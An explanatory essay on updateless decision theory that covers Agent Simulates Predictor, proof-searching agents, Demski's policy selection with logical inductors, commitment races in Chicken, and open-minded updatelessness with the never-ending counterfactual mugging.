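Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent's program to the end, but it can reason about the program in general terms, much as someone can be sure that a chess engine will beat her without working out its moves. This is the problem of Agent Simulates Predictor:

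1. The predictor studies the agent's program, then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty.
2. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns what it predicted.
3. The agent treats the prediction as settled, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whether the opaque box is full or empty.
4. The agent therefore takes both boxes, whatever it learned in step 2.
5. The predictor could foresee this without knowing what the agent would learn, so it left the box empty.

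The agent gets $1,000. With a slower computer, it might have known only that the prediction would match its act, and taken the million.

A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post on the problem argued that if the simulation shows that the agent has already made up its mind, the decision that matters came earlier. The question of what the agent should have decided then is Newcomb's problem again. This is close to the preprocessing argument, but it doesn't explain how the agent could decide before running the simulation.

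More computing power does not always cause this harm. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the LessWrong user orthonormal (2015) works through two cases with agents that search for proofs. One player reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA) and the other in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that whatever PA proves about numbers is true.

In the first case, Omega searches through PA proofs without limit, while the agent checks ZFC proofs up to some length N. The agent finds a short proof that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does, so one-boxing leads to the million. It finds no proof of anything better, so it takes one box. This can be proved in PA by tracing the agent's search step by step, so Omega finds a proof and fills the box.

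In the second case, Omega and the agent swap methods, so Omega checks ZFC proofs up to length N and the agent searches PA proofs without limit. The agent can follow Omega's whole search, so it can establish whether the box is full. Depending on the result, it proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000 or to $1,000, and it takes both in either case. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes, so Omega leaves the box empty.

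A commenter on the post noted that the second agent cannot prove from its axioms that Omega's axioms are consistent, so one could argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. The commenter still worried that the agent can prove that one-boxing pays nothing but cannot prove that it pays a million. In the first case, the agent knows the prediction only as something that depends on its own act, whereas in the second it has worked out the prediction separately and its reasoning no longer includes that dependence.

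### Agents that are easy to predict

The 2014 thread's time-limited predictor, which pays only if it quickly finds a proof of one-boxing, also penalises long calculations. One participant complained that Omega would have to solve the halting problem, the impossible task of deciding whether any given program ever stops. The reply was that Omega only has to deal with agents that choose within a day or so, and these programs do stop. Another participant said that an agent could simulate Omega while deliberating, but would be paying for computing time while simpler agents collected a million dollars.

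Suppose Omega spends at most a million steps looking for a proof that a program will take one box. One program decides to take one box after a short argument, and Omega finds the proof in a thousand steps. Another reaches the same decision after ten billion steps of reasoning that Omega cannot shorten, so Omega runs out of steps. Both programs have the same policy, but the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing. The game therefore violates policy fairness, the assumption behind the proof that UDT1.1 has no reason to modify itself.

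The preprocessing argument is right that the slow program has good reason to replace itself with the quick one before Omega looks. But the quick program doesn't need to have stored its answer. It can work through its short argument at 2 pm, as long as Omega can follow that argument at 11 am. A program earns the money by being easy to predict, and rewriting its code early is only one way to become predictable.

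Readers of Slepnev's post wondered whether an agent could stop itself from using long proofs. One asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than N would leave it with only $1,000. The reply was that finding a long proof does no harm unless the agent acts on it. An agent that ignored the proof would succeed, but the decision rules available at the time gave it no way to do that.

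### Picking a policy before the calculation is finished

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a rule that does. It relies on a logical inductor, a process that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes each statement as a stock and its probability as a price set each day, while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. The prices must be good enough that no trader can make unlimited profits using a strategy that is quick to compute and has limited possible losses. An inductor might first give a probability of about one half to the claim that some distant digit of π is even, then move towards 0 or 1 once it can compute the digit.

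Demski's agent runs the inductor to day n before it acts, but chooses its policy on an earlier day, f(n). For example, n might be 1,000 and f(n) might be 10. The steps are:

1. Run the inductor to day 10.
2. Use the probabilities from that day to estimate the expected utility of each policy in a limited set. Each policy is a program that takes a later day's probabilities and returns an action.
3. Pick the policy with the highest estimate.
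4. Run the inductor to day 1,000, give the results to the chosen policy, and do what it prescribes.

The agent occasionally picks a policy more or less at random, so in the five-and-ten problem it eventually learns to take the $10. The set of candidate policies also has to grow slowly, because if the agent compared thousands of policies it knew little about, the one with the highest estimate would probably be an overestimated one.

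Suppose a predictor can run the inductor only to day 100. The agent can compute everything the predictor does, as in Agent Simulates Predictor. But it picks its policy on day 10, when it doesn't yet know the prediction and can still see that the prediction will depend on the policy. It picks one-boxing. The predictor reproduces those ten days of computation, finds the policy and fills the box. By day 1,000 the agent knows that the box is full, but it still one-boxes because its policy doesn't depend on that knowledge.

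Demski also considers predictors that respond to probabilities. If the predictor fills the box whenever it predicts at least a 95 percent chance of one-boxing, the best policy is to take one box slightly more than 95 percent of the time. At 96 percent, the agent averages $1,000,040, because it also collects the extra $1,000 in 4 percent of cases. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to the probability of one-boxing, the best policy is always to take one box.

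### Too early and too late

The method works only if the early stage falls in the right place. With a predictor that stops on day 100, the possibilities are roughly these:

| Day on which the agent picks its policy | What it knows by then | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing | A policy with little to recommend it |
| 10 | How the payoffs work, but not the prediction | One box, $1,000,000 |
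| 500 | The prediction as well | Both boxes, $1,000 |

Counterfactual mugging raises the same difficulty if Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. While the inductor gives each result a probability of one half, paying is the better policy, just as with a real coin. An agent that picks its policy at that stage will pay, even if it later computes the digit and finds that it has lost. If the digit is so easy to compute that the inductor has already computed it by that stage, the agent refuses.

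Moving the early stage further back would cover easier digits. Demski sees this as a trade-off, because an agent that is uncertain about easier calculations also has to take crazier possibilities seriously. When asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and settle its response as soon as it detected one, he answered that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise a mugging or work out what to do about it.

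Another suggestion was to add a stage, so that on day 3 the agent chooses how it will choose, on day 10, a policy for day 1,000. According to a later reply, this better protects the agent against learning too much, but gives more power to decisions it makes when it knows less. The problem also has no general solution, according to the reply. To choose the right day, the agent would have to know which facts it should learn before committing, and it could know that only by thinking for a long time or by having a lucky prior.

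Even the inductor's first day can be too late to fix a policy. Suppose a creator examined an agent's code and ran it only after finding that it would plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but prefers it to never existing. If it picks its policy before it knows that it exists, it will plant them. But someone might reasonably have given the inductor facts about the agent, or data from its senses, at the outset. The agent could then infer at an early stage that it exists, and planting flowers would seem to be a nuisance with no benefit.

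UDT does not specify how early an agent with limited computation should fix its policy. The agent is supposed to judge policies by its prior, but the theory leaves open which mathematical facts that prior should already contain. Demski calls policy selection "a dirty hack", though one that solves more problems at once than any other he knew of.

It doesn't solve them all. In Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of its random trials. If the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it will cross only as a random trial, so the troll will blow up the bridge and the proof will be correct. By Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, the agent can find such a proof, so it stays off a bridge that it could have crossed safely. Starting with a shorter early stage only postpones this, because f(n) grows with n and the stage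 eventually becomes long enough to include the proof. Demski had not checked this argument in detail, and one commenter doubted it.

### Early in the calculation and early by the clock

Ten "days" of an inductor's work might take less than a second. The agent can see the boxes at 2 pm, run days 1 to 10, pick its policy, run the remaining days and then act. The predictor may have run the same ten days at 11 am. The agent's first ten days come before the prediction in the order of the calculation, although they happen three hours later by the clock. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski (2019) calls this order logical time.

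The early stage therefore differs from the preprocessing step of the 2014 argument, which rewrote the agent's code before the scan. Demski's agent doesn't need a chance to rewrite itself, and it gets the million even if the predictor finishes its work before anyone switches the agent on.

One premise of the preprocessing argument was that the agent compares nothing when the boxes arrive. This is false here, because the agent can make the comparison at 2 pm, but something similar is true of the later stage. Once the agent has selected "take one box whatever you learn" on day 10, the other 990 days of calculation cannot change the act.

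Other policies leave more to the later stage. The policy "Take whichever action has the highest expected utility on day 1,000" leaves it to compare all the actions. In a prisoner's dilemma, Demski thinks the early stage might select a policy of cooperating with a probability slightly higher than the estimated probability that the other player cooperates. The later stage then has to supply only that estimate. If choosing means comparing alternatives, this agent may choose in the early stage, in the later stage, or partly in each, depending on which policy it picks.

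Demski disliked that the policy is locked in and would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use. An agent can compare whole policies without fixing one permanently. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a learning agent that keeps a set of candidate policies and considers several possible environments. At every step, it rates each policy by its expected reward in the worst of those environments, picks the best policy, draws an action from it, and then updates its beliefs. The agent also passes its policy to the environment, which can then respond to the policy as Newcomb's predictor does.

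### The race to decide first

In his 2019 essay, Demski argued that the difficulty is more fundamental than finding the right day. UDT is supposed to choose its policy before it updates, but thinking longer is itself a kind of updating, because an agent that finishes a calculation learns its result. A version called UDT2 decides how long to think before choosing, but its early beliefs must at least be good enough for it to judge how bad they are, or it may choose too soon. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs formed after a short calculation.

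Interacting with other agents gives an updateless agent a further reason to choose its policy early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver visibly cannot swerve, the other must either swerve or crash. As Demski puts it, an updateless agent wants the option of moving first in every game. Choosing early seems to have no downside, since one of the policies the agent can choose is to wait and decide later.

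Fixing a policy early works well against an opponent that simply responds to what it sees. But if both players are updateless, each tries to fix its policy before it learns anything about the other's, which Demski describes as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a policy is also harder than choosing an act, and the agents have less time to think about it.

An agent that is better at prediction can lose to one that moves first. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a game in which a human and a UDT agent that searches for proofs each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human expects the agent to predict whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. It treats her number as fixed, just as the agent in Agent Simulates Predictor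 treats the contents of the box as fixed.

One reader suggested that an updateless agent should instead be known for always writing 5, so that nobody would gain by writing 9. This policy works well against people who know about it and respond to it, but the agent gets nothing against someone who has already committed to 9.

Copies of one agent can avoid such clashes because they start from the same prior and so select the same policy. Demski points out that different agents have no such guarantee. People's beliefs are similar largely because they have learned about the same world, so agents that set aside everything they have learned lose their grounds for expecting others to start from similar beliefs.

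### Revising a policy when new possibilities come to mind

An agent that commits itself in a hurry may overlook a possibility that would have changed its commitment. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what the agent should do if it thinks of that possibility later. Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor that works out how she would respond and then moves first. If the predictor swerves and Alice drives on, she gets 0. If it drives on and she swerves, she gets −1. If both drive on, they crash and she gets −10.

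Alice compares a policy of always driving on with a policy of swerving if the predictor drives on. A normal predictor swerves if it expects the first policy and drives on if it expects the second. Alice then learns that the predictor may be crazy, in which case it always drives on. If she gives this probability c, the first policy is worth −10c and the second is worth −1, so the second is better if c is above 0.1.

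Suppose Alice had never thought of crazy predictors when she adopted the first policy, and the idea occurs to her only when she sees the predictor drive on. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to the plan and crashes, while if she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had known of this possibility, and swerves if her answer is 0.5.

Unlike an ordinary updater, she uses the revised prior without conditioning it on what she has seen. If her answer is 0.05, she drives on, because −0.5 is better than −1, even though the predictor has just acted as a crazy one would.

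Other agents can also exploit open-mindedness. If a normal predictor foresees that driving on will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, it will drive on. She then gets −1 against an opponent that would have swerved if she had stayed closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that in some games no policy both prevents this kind of exploitation and is best by the revised prior. They prefer the policy that is best by the revised prior, but allow that an open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded, for example if other agents find closed-minded policies easier to predict.

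One commenter summarized the approach as doing what you would have committed to, according to a prior you reconstruct now, without ever committing your later self to anything. On this description, the agent compares policies again whenever its prior changes, so an early choice holds only until the agent thinks of something new. Another commenter distrusted reconstructing a prior at all.

Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, gives a different reason for revising the prior, which is that we may not know the right one. He imagines people who are about to build a powerful AI and want it to use the human prior, but have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. They would want the AI to find out which candidate is correct and use that one, even if it was otherwise updateless.

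Demski also describes a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Omega tosses one coin, the agent loses, and Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the agent would have received $10,000 for every week in which it would have paid. Under the original prior, each payment is as worthwhile as the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects that many people who would gladly pay at first would feel foolish by the hundredth week.

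He thinks this shows that UDT conflicts with learning. An agent needs a broad prior to discover what sort of world it is in, but a broad prior includes many strange worlds. One of his examples is a world of lizards who give large rewards to anyone whose policy is to refuse muggings on Earth. If the agent's prior gives that world enough weight, it will refuse on Earth. The lizards resemble No-mega, except that the agent keeps trying to please them however much experience it has of Earth.

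One remedy is for the agent to update after a delay. Suppose that each week it updates on everything it had learned up to 52 weeks earlier, and applies UDT to the resulting beliefs. It pays Omega 52 times, for a total of $5,200, and stops in week 53, when it updates on the result of the toss. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because it would always be using beliefs from before the latest toss.

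Demski raises the main objection through an imaginary critic. In week 1 the agent can foresee that it will stop paying in week 53, which is a mistake according to its week 1 beliefs, so it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it never stops. Demski replied that he knew of no proof that a UDT agent would avoid rewriting itself either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since proved that UDT1.1 avoids it in problems that satisfy policy fairness. But Demski also expected an agent with a broad prior to know so little at first that it would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance.
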